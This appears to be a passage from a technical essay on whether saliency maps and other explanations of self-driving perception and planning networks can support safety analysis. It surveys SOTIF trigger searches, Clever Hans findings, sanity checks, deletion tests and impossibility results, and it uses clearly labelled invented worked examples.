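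A runtime monitor checks the system while it drives. It might compare the planned path with radar returns and brake if the path runs through an object. This doesn't require anyone to know why the network chose that path. The National Academies want monitoring built into deployed systems, along with periodic re-evaluation by auditors, because a model's performance can degrade as conditions change. But a monitor guards only against failures its designers anticipated, and one that uses the same camera as the planner may miss the same pedestrian.

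### Interpretable models for camera-based driving

Rudin wants to replace the opaque model itself. She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. She and her co-authors expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify for such decisions.

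Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. A model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She also argues more generally that a finite dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can follow.

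Rudin admits that interpretability has no clear definition for images. Her main example is a prototype network for recognising birds. During training it selects patches of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It then compares patches of a new image with these prototypes and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The similarities are part of the computation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks.

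Driving is a harder case, since a planner has to produce a trajectory rather than a label. The prototype network also learns its own measure of similarity, so engineers who saw that a patch matched a pedestrian prototype could not tell whether the person or the stripes caused the match.

Recent work on end-to-end planners mostly tries to make an opaque network readable after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) presents SMTS, a planner that uses a single front-facing camera. On a dataset of rare scenes such as construction sites, its planned positions were on average 1.40 metres from the reference positions, against 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three existing planners. The test was open-loop, meaning that the planner's choices did not affect what happened next. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the planner's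 internal signals as combinations of a few features. They edited images to check that the features corresponded to visible things, and altered individual features to check that the planned path changed predictably.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) similarly breaks an end-to-end driving model's internal signals into concepts, links these to the scores of candidate trajectories, and tests the links by suppressing individual components. The researchers present their framework as the first structured and general way to interpret such models' decisions.

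In both systems, the readable features come from a separate decomposition of the network's signals, so neither is interpretable by design in Rudin's sense. Her objection that a simplified account must be wrong somewhere still applies. The interventions give these features better support than a saliency map has by itself, but this is also expected under the redundancy dilemma.

Developers can already build an interpretable planner that applies written rules to a list of objects. Its log would show why it chose a path, but not why the camera network left a pedestrian off the list. Prototype networks suggest that Babic and colleagues go too far in saying that requiring interpretability would mean giving up deep learning altogether. But nobody has yet shown that an interpretable system can match opaque ones across the whole task of driving from cameras. Rudin's weaker proposal, to require developers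 to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, fits driving better. Developers would have to build such a system and show assessors how much accuracy the opaque one gains.

### What the sceptics still accept

Rudin comes closest to rejecting explanations altogether, because she opposes them for both high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. But she describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on X-ray images, a label for the type of machine, and says that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem. She also grants that saliency maps can help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores.

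Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations a condition of approval, but they accept that researchers may use them to generate testable hypotheses or improve a system.

Ghassemi and colleagues' objection, as Cinà and colleagues report it, is narrower still. They object to explanations of individual predictions, but they think explanations can help show how a model behaves in general, which is what an assessor wants to know. Their position therefore conflicts least with the York proposal, provided that a developer can turn maps of single camera frames into an account of the whole model.

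## The view that explanations suggest hazards and tests confirm them

The third position turns Babic and colleagues' concession that explanations can generate hypotheses into a rule for safety work. An explanation may start an inquiry, but it does not itself count as evidence in the safety case. If a test confirms what the explanation suggested, the test result counts instead.

Philosophers of science draw a similar line between discovery and justification. By his own account, the chemist August Kekulé thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, which chemists accepted because of experiments. Similarly, an unfaithful saliency map can lead engineers to a real hazard without weakening the safety case. When engineers test a hazard they have found, nobody has to settle how faithful the explanation was.

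### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, classifies driving scenarios by whether developers have identified them and whether the system behaves safely in them. For a car approaching pedestrians, the classes might contain these examples:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A marked crossing at dusk, after 400 successful track runs | A crossing with worn paint, after tests in which the car did not slow |
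| Unknown | A pedestrian with a ladder, whom nobody has tried but the car would avoid | A low sun behind the pedestrian, before anyone has noticed its effect |

Developers search for unknown unsafe scenarios. When they find one, they change the system until it handles the scenario safely, or they narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude it. They can't list the unsafe scenarios they haven't found, so they try to leave as few as possible and judge the remaining risk against quantitative acceptance criteria.

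"Unknown" can also refer to what the vehicle doesn't know, which may differ from what its engineers know. The safety engineer Kaushik Madala uses the word this way in UL Solutions' interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*. An engineer may know that a low sun dazzles cameras without knowing whether a particular network can handle it. Madala also finds that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross highways, although about 18% of American pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways.

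A triggering condition does harm only in combination with an insufficiency. Suppose a detector's insufficiency is its reliance on the contrast between a person's outline and the background. When a low sun behind the person washes out the outline, the detector misses the person and the car doesn't brake. The sun is the triggering condition, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. The sun would be harmless if the car also had a radar that detected the person.

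Engineers often look for triggering conditions by reasoning about the design. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research that applied system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to lane-keeping assistance. In STPA, engineers start from a control action, such as steering or braking, and work out when giving or withholding it would be dangerous. This works less well inside a learned network, because engineers don't know what the network responds to. Explanations are attractive here because they might draw attention to a condition that nobody would have found by reasoning.

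### From missed pedestrians to a tested trigger

The following example takes a learned pedestrian detector through the whole procedure. All its figures are invented.

The engineers begin by collecting 1,200 failures from 40,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians. The detector missed 896 people and detected another 304 late, though still in time to stop. Madala recommends tracking such near misses because they help show where hazardous events are likely.

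The engineers then compute a saliency map for each failure. When the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to explain, so they explain the low pedestrian score it gave to the place where the person stood. One suitable method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels, so that their relevance scores add up to the original score. A region with negative relevance counted as evidence against a pedestrian being there.

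Nobody can study 1,200 maps one by one, so the engineers crop each map around the pedestrian and let an algorithm group them. A common measure of the similarity between two maps h₁ and h₂ is

s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. One of the resulting groups contains 80 failures with strongly negative relevance in a bright band around the pedestrian's outline.

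The engineers find a low sun behind the pedestrian in 66 of the 80 camera images in this group. The sun is in that position in only 2% of all encounters, so they propose a low sun as a trigger. So far this is only a correlation, because scenes with a low sun also tend to have long shadows, commuter traffic and visible dirt on the windscreen, and any of these might be the real cause.

To separate them, the engineers build 500 new scenes in a simulator and render each one twice, changing nothing but the sun. They need new scenes because they selected the original 80 for being failures. The detector's results are:

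| | Detected without low sun | Missed without low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with low sun | 426 | 4 |
| Missed with low sun | 64 | 6 |

The miss rate rises from 2% (10 of 500) to 14% (70 of 500), an increase of 12 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 15. The sun changed the result in 68 scenes. If it had no systematic effect, about half of these would have changed in each direction, but 64 changed from a detection to a miss. A weaker result would need more caution, since engineers who test 40 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level should expect two to appear significant by chance. Simulated glare may also differ from glare in a real lens, so the engineers repeat a smaller version of the test on a track near sunset.

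The engineers then record the condition, the insufficiency, the hazardous behaviour and how often the condition occurs in the hazard analysis, which need not include the saliency maps. The sun was low behind the pedestrian in 800 of the 40,000 encounters. The detector missed 14% of these pedestrians, or 112. At a miss rate of 2% it would have missed 16, so the condition was responsible for about 96 of the 896 misses. The engineers might retrain the detector on backlit pedestrians, add a radar or make the car drive more slowly into a low sun, and they would then rerun the matched scenes.

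If the matched scenes had shown no change, the engineers would have dropped the sun as a trigger but would still have had 80 failures to account for.

### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

The best-known success of this approach comes from image classification. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed LRP maps for two systems trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both systems recognised horses very accurately. The high scores for one, a deep neural network, fell on the horse and its rider. The high scores for the other, an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag that nobody had noticed.

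The researchers then edited the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from car to horse. The maps led the researchers to the tag, but the claim that the older classifier relied on it rests on the results of these edits.

To avoid reading maps one at a time, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters the maps by similarity. It sorted the older classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a flaw in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network accepted only square images, so software padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain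 blue. The network had learned to treat this border as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the flaw. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed substantially.

SpRAy still needs someone to look at the groups and recognise what is odd about them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method with a score for how cleanly the maps separate into groups. Analysts can use this score to decide which classes to examine first.

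A search that turns up nothing odd is much weaker evidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that maps of individual predictions cannot show that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts, but says that clustering should reveal all of a model's strategies to analysts with enough knowledge of the domain. That seems too strong, because clustering covers only the images in the dataset, and a driving network may respond to something the fleet has never recorded.

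### Automotive studies

The closest automotive work comes from the University of Luxembourg. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which clusters the heat maps of a network's failures so that engineers can look for a common cause in each cluster. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) introduced SEDE, which also searches for a precise trigger and tests it. They applied SEDE to networks that monitor the driver, including two that estimate head pose and one that locates points on the face.

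HUDD sorted the failures of these three networks into 31 clusters. For each cluster, SEDE searches a simulator's settings for faces in the cluster that make the network fail, and then for similar faces on which it succeeds. A rule-learning algorithm compares the two sets and produces a readable condition, such as a head turned more than 60 degrees with the light at an angle above 45 degrees. Like the matched scenes in the low-sun example, the successful faces help rule out features that the failures share by accident.

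Fahmy and colleagues then checked the rules by measuring the networks' accuracy on images that fit them. Accuracy dropped by up to 80% on these images, and retraining on such images raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

This shows that the procedure can work from start to finish, but the evidence is limited. The real test pictures for both head-pose networks showed a single person, and the networks classified only about half of them correctly. Street scenes also vary far more than drivers' faces. The simulator searches averaged 80 hours for two of the networks and 400 for the third, which used a more detailed simulator.

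*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that learns readable rules for the operating conditions, such as weather or lighting, in which a road-perception component becomes unreliable. It uses records of how the component behaved, not maps of what influenced its output, so it is closer to searching the failures directly. A developer deciding whether to invest in explanations would want to know how many failure triggers they suggested, how many of those tests confirmed, and how many hours each one took. No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report these figures.

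### Cues that nobody suspects

The procedure is weakest at the step from a map to a proposed trigger. In the low-sun example, the engineers recognised the sun when they saw it, but they might not have recognised a cue they had no reason to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and made some of the networks rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classed a network as spurious if adding the cue to a picture switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

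When the tag was in the picture and the analyst knew to look for it, the saliency methods did fairly well. On an index of visual similarity where 1 means identical, their maps for hand X-ray networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Under the middle position, these false alarms only add test time. Background blur is more worrying, because the methods could not reliably reveal it even to analysts who knew about it. Fog, glare and dirt on a lens also spread across much of an image, and a SOTIF analysis has to find such conditions.

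An analyst who doesn't suspect a cue may have no pictures that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by using pictures without the cue to compare maps from networks that relied on it with maps from normal networks. They conclude that the methods give no conclusive sign of the problem, but their figures leave some room for doubt. For three of the four saliency methods, the maps from the two kinds of hand X-ray network had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own guide to the index. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studies the same situation and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective in it. However, a developer usually has one network and no normal one to compare it with, and a map that looks different doesn't identify the cue.

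Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious classifier was 4. With saliency maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious cues. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV, a method that tests a network's reliance on a concept chosen by the user, gave a median of 2. A hazard analysis doesn't need people to reject a model outright, since mild unease can be enough to justify another look, but unease alone doesn't tell an engineer which scenes to build.

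In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve flaws in an image classifier, one of which made it report a bullfrog whenever a smiley emoji appeared. They then ran 16 saliency methods on pictures containing a patch that set off a flaw, such as the emoji, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the picture without using the network. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, where engineers would first have to find pictures that set off the flaw.

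Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that construct images to provoke a chosen output and so need no example of the trigger. They showed the images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. None of the methods worked for flaws triggered by a change in the whole picture's style. Casper and colleagues point out that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because planting creates an unusually strong association. They also say it is unclear how heavily failure on twelve multiple-choice questions should count against a method.

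A success rate below half would still help engineers who test every suggestion, and constructed images could in principle reveal a trigger that is missing from the recordings. But those engineers would not have a list of eight options to choose from.

### Searching the failures directly

In the low-sun example, the engineers didn't strictly need the maps. If the recordings had included the sun's position, a simple table would have shown a miss rate of 14% with a low sun behind the pedestrian and 2% otherwise. In advice published by UL Solutions, Madala similarly warns that an overall accuracy of 95% can hide lower accuracy for pedestrians with particular clothing or of a particular age. However, engineers can tabulate only the attributes they thought to record.

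Grouping the failure images by appearance avoids this problem and doesn't require explanations either. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 pipelines for grouping the failures of six networks, most of them automotive. They planted known causes of failure, such as darkness, blur or a hand over the mouth, and measured each group's purity, the largest share of its images with the same cause. Pipelines that described images by general visual features, taken from a network trained on everyday photographs and not trained further, had a median purity of 80%. Those that used heat maps or a compressed version of the image had a median of 65%. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail to capture causes that affect every pixel. The team had earlier developed both HUDD and SAFE, a method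 that groups images by general visual features, so the result favours one of its own methods over another.

Heat maps did better on failures that the researchers had not planted. On the three networks where they could check this, a heat-map pipeline produced the purest groups, at 92% against 87% for the pipeline they recommend overall. But its groups covered 91% of the causes, while the recommended pipeline covered all of them. Attaoui and colleagues prioritize coverage because an engineer can work with a slightly mixed group but not with a cause that has no group. None of the pipelines they examined worked well for causes behind fewer than 5% of the failures.

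The evidence mostly favours studying failures by looking at the images themselves, but the case for explanations is stronger where the system has not failed. The tags helped the horse classifier get its test pictures right, so studying its errors would have given little reason to suspect them. A network that slows for painted stripes will likewise behave well at every recorded crossing that has them. An engineer who grouped the maps from these successful scenes might notice the stripes and build a test crossing without paint. A procedure that starts from misses never produces those maps, so developers who use explanations should run them on successes as well.

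A simulator that varied paint, clothing and light at random might find the same problem without any explanations. Which approach is better depends on how many tests each needs. Suppose engineers have 200 candidate conditions, ten of which are real triggers, and enough time to test 40. Choosing at random, they would find two on average. If they used explanations to choose, and one in eight of the chosen candidates was real, they would find five. A fair trial would give two teams the same network and the same number of hours, and let only one use explanations.

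Even in the better case, five triggers remain, which is a problem for the rule that explanations earn no credit. A safety case also has to argue that few unknown unsafe scenarios are left, and developers will naturally cite how thoroughly they searched. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates confidence in a piece of evidence from confidence in the inference that rests on it. The matched scenes are good evidence about low sun. But the inference from "we fixed every trigger we found" to "few triggers remain" depends on how good the search was, and if explanations guided the search, it also depends on how reliable those explanations were.

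Developers could estimate how many triggers they have missed by running two separate searches and comparing the results, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose a search with explanations finds 12 triggers, a search of the failures finds 15, and nine appear in both. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. Together they found 18, which leaves about two. But a trigger that is hard to find by one method is probably hard to find by the other, so the true number left is likely to be higher.

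## Whether saliency maps and probes reflect what the network uses

A search guided by explanations depends on how reliable those explanations are. Supporters and sceptics tend to make different assumptions about that reliability, but experiments can test it. Researchers test a saliency map by altering the network or the image and checking whether the map is consistent with the result. They test a probe by altering the features it reads.

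### Three ways to compute a saliency map

Let S(x) be the output that needs explaining, such as the braking signal for a camera image x. Gradient saliency gives pixel i the score

∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. This score can be close to zero for a pedestrian whom the network has detected with full confidence, because a slightly brighter coat makes no difference.

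Integrated gradients avoids this by comparing the image with a baseline x̄, usually a black image, and accumulating the gradients on the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

These two methods can disagree about the same function. Suppose a braking signal depends on the visibility p of a pedestrian and the visibility s of the painted stripes:

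S(p, s) = min(p, 1) + 0.2s

The pedestrian's contribution stops growing once p reaches 1. In a scene where p = 2 and s = 1, the signal is 1.2, and the methods give these scores:

| | Pedestrian | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline p = 0, s = 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Actual fall in the signal when the item disappears | 1 | 0.2 |

Both calculations are correct. Making this pedestrian slightly more visible would change nothing, as the gradient indicates. But an engineer who wants to know whether the car would brake without the pedestrian gets the right answer only from integrated gradients.

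Integrated gradients also fails if the baseline is badly chosen. With a baseline of p = 2 and s = 0, the pedestrian scores zero because the factor in front of the integral, the input minus the baseline, is zero. A black coat scores zero for the same reason when the baseline is a black image. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, call this flaw fatal for driving, where black cars and black clothing are common.

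NVIDIA researchers developed VisualBackProp, an early method for explaining steering networks. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applies it to PilotNet, which learned from human drivers to steer using a single front-facing camera. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which produce grids showing where patterns occur in the image, followed by three fully connected layers that lead to the steering output. VisualBackProp averages the grids in each convolutional layer, enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the one below, and multiplies the two. It repeats this down to the input image, so a region scores high only if it was active at every level. *VisualBackProp* (2016) reports that the method takes less computation than running the network and gives results similar to layer-wise relevance propagation.

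The fully connected layers play no part in calculating this saliency map. If engineers replaced them with layers that steered the opposite way, the map would stay the same. It can therefore show what the convolutional layers detect, but not how the fully connected layers use it to steer.

Bojarski and his co-authors tested their saliency maps by enlarging the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifting them sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. Across 200 images, the median steering output changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. The highlighted regions therefore contained most of what PilotNet used to steer. However, lane lines and road edges are also the sharpest edges in many road scenes, so regions picked by a simple edge detector might have passed the same test.

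Later work has not always included such a test. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) modified VisualBackProp for a self-driving wheelchair and judged the changes by how clear and natural the maps looked, which is a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers write that a clearer map let them "judge with more confidence" that the wheelchair had stopped for a stop sign.

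### Randomising the weights and the labels

An edge detector does not use the network, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed two tests. The weight test replaces the network's trained weights with random values, working from the output layer towards the input, and recomputes the map. The label test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, the altered network lacks what the original learned from the correct labels, so its maps should differ from the original's.

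They ran the tests on image classifiers, including a large network for everyday photographs and small ones for handwritten digits. The results differed by method:

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Signed scores lose their correlation with the originals, but the object's outline stays visible | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
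| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

Grad-CAM weights the activation grids of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner map by discarding negative values as gradients pass back through the network. If this map is the same for a trained and an untrained network, its likelihood ratio for distinguishing them is 1, so it deserves no weight as evidence.

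Integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradients by the image itself, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the picture. A reviewer would therefore see a pedestrian's outline whatever the network had learned, although a numerical comparison of the maps' signed values would show that they differ.

Passing these tests shows only that the map depends on the weights or the labels. A method that always highlighted the wrong region would still pass if that region differed for every network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

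Failing a sanity check may also be weaker evidence against a saliency method than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a picture contains only a digit on a black background, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit, since there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were faithful to both networks.

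To avoid this, they designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For the trained network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both gave maps focused on the espresso. For networks without that training, the maps covered both halves. So guided backpropagation can depend on the trained weights, and its earlier failure came at least partly from the choice of pictures.

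This restores only a little confidence in the saliency methods, since Yona and Greenfeld present example images and consider only the weight test. They mainly conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, because both methods passed once the task changed.

Driving footage shares some of the digits' weakness. The road is in roughly the same place in every frame and its markings stand out, so even an untrained network's map may highlight them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to object detectors, which have a similar problem because the correct region is usually the detected object itself. A developer would learn more from scenes with several candidate regions, such as one pedestrian stepping into the road and another walking away from it.

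### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a deletion test, engineers replace an image's pixels, usually with a plain colour or a blur, starting with those the saliency map scores highest. They record the network's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the output curve is good. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

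In the two-input example, integrated gradients ranks the pedestrian first. Removing the pedestrian and then the stripes lowers the signal from 1.2 to 0.2 and then to 0, and the area under that curve is 0.40. The gradient ranks the stripes first. Removing the inputs in that order lowers the signal from 1.2 to 1.0 and then to 0, for an area of 0.80. A smaller area is better, so integrated gradients scores higher, but it has an advantage because the method and the test both use zero to represent an absent input.

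The main objection is that deletion creates unnatural images. A driving network's training images don't include streets with grey holes in them, so its output may change because of the hole rather than the loss of what was there. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a test of saliency maps for one pedestrian detector on two driving datasets. Deletion scores depended on how strongly the detector had responded to the pedestrian before deletion. Even at equal response strength, the maps scored worse on one dataset than on the other in the middle of the strength range. The study does not determine whether the maps were worse or the detector reacted differently to the masks. It recommends validating explanations separately for each operating domain before using them in a safety case.

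The two tests can also favour different methods. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), the method with the best deletion results was not the best at insertion, which tended to reward broader maps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that neither score constrains the computation inside the network. A network could reach its usual answer from a partly masked image through a different computation, and the map would still score well.

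Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, ran both tests on three end-to-end planners that turn six camera views into a trajectory, as part of a study of whether maps can warn of planning errors. They measured how far the planned trajectory moved when they masked parts of the images. On 1,000 recorded samples, the results for the planner UniAD were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
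|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |

RISE masks regions at random. EAGLE and the new method search for regions that preserve the trajectory when kept and change it when removed, which is almost exactly what the tests measure. Their good scores show that the search worked, but they aren't an independent check of the maps. All three methods also used the same masking as the tests, so a planner that reacted oddly to masked patches could distort both the maps and the scores. Speed matters too, since EAGLE took about an hour and three quarters for a single sample.

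### Planting a known mechanism

Engineers can judge a saliency map most directly when they have trained the network to rely on a known cue. The studies of planted X-ray tags and emoji triggers did this for image classifiers and found saliency maps unreliable. In driving, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It examines whether a network relies on the same parts of a real street scene and its simulated copy, which matters to anyone who tests hazards in a simulator. For each image, the researchers searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and used the location of the changed pixels as the map.

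In a constructed case with a planted mechanism, the researchers' method detected the mechanism, but comparing outputs missed it. They then compared real scenes with generated copies, using a steering network and two outputs of a road-segmentation network. On scenes held out of the generators' training, the difference between the maps had almost no correlation with how well the outputs agreed (rank correlations of −0.07 to −0.02).

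That last result may mean that the networks often reached similar outputs for different reasons, as Safaei and colleagues suspect, or that the maps are noisy. Comparison with a second explanation method gives some reason for caution. The two methods agreed on how the ten image generators ranked for detecting the drivable area, but Safaei and colleagues consider the rankings for steering and lane lines unreliable. They describe their framework as a diagnostic, not a standalone safety certificate.

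### An impossibility theorem for common methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it gives each input the score that the input's own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

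The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores for one example and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour nearby. For instance, braking might increase or decrease as the pedestrian becomes more visible. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both probabilities are for the worst-case model that fits the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

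specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do equally well, with both probabilities at 0.5.

Let x, the only input to two networks, be the pedestrian's visibility, with a baseline of 0. Network A's braking signal is S(x) = x. Network B's signal rises as 2x until x = 0.75 and then falls as 3 − 2x. Both signals are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires the pedestrian's score to be 1 in both networks. But if the pedestrian becomes slightly more visible, A brakes harder and B brakes less. The plain gradient at x = 1 distinguishes the networks, since it is 1 for A and −2 for B.

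The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the example and that the baseline includes values outside it, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either hypothesised way near the example and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition.

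The guarantee covers the worst case, so it does not show how often trained driving networks resemble the troublesome pairs. It also does not apply to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. But removing a pedestrian is a large change, so their proof is of little help to an engineer.

Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test on eight standard datasets. On the three image datasets, plain gradients and two other local methods did no better. These tests scored individual pixels, whereas a safety engineer usually asks about whole objects. The theorem extends to groups of features, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a positive result for attributions designed around groups. Scores for objects may therefore still work better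 than scores for pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In their example, an engineer wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is impractical for a whole camera image and practical only for a few chosen edits, such as removing the pedestrian or the paint.

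### What a test for a trajectory planner would look like

Few tests of this kind exist for driving networks, and no published study appears to have tried weight randomisation, label randomisation or planted cues on saliency maps of a planner that outputs a trajectory. Two 2026 studies come close by directly measuring what a planner depends on. *What Do They See?* (2026) removed objects from camera images in 210 scenes and measured how far a driving VLA's trajectory moved. The model's trajectory varies between runs, so the researchers compared averages over several samples. Comparing only the closest pair of trajectories would have made some objects look unimportant by chance.

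*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) set the features of one detected road user to zero inside a planner called SparseDrive, then reran only the part that plans the path. This avoids having to edit the road user out of six camera views, but a row of zeros may be as unlike the planner's training data as a grey hole in an image is unlike a camera network's.

Such measurements could provide the answer key for a test of saliency maps. To find out whether the maps explain why a planner slows, engineers could proceed as follows:

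1. Choose a quantity to explain, such as the distance the car plans to cover in the next three seconds, averaged over repeated samples.
2. Rerun the unedited scene several times to see how much that average varies by chance.
3. Render the scene in a simulator with each object missing in turn, and record the change in planned distance.
4. Compute a saliency map for the same quantity and add up its scores over each object.
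5. Compare the two rankings, and repeat the comparison with an edge detector and with a planner whose weights are random.

For one crossing scene, the invented results might look like this, with chance variation of about 0.2 metres:

| Object | Share of the map's total score | Change in planned distance when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 45% | 0.3 m |
| Car ahead | 30% | 1.2 m |
| Painted stripes | 15% | 4.1 m |
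| Shopfront | 10% | 0.1 m |

The planner slows mainly for the stripes, even though the map looks right. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.2. One scene is weak evidence, so engineers would need to test several hundred, including some with planners trained to rely on a planted cue, such as a roadside sticker that appears whenever the recorded driver brakes. They would also have to remove some objects together. For example, if two pedestrians cross side by side and only one is removed, the planner may slow just as much for the other.

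For the label test, engineers would pair each scene with a trajectory recorded in a different scene. They should swap trajectories only between scenes with similar starting speeds. Otherwise, the swap would also break the link in the training data between the vehicle's current speed and the distance it can cover.

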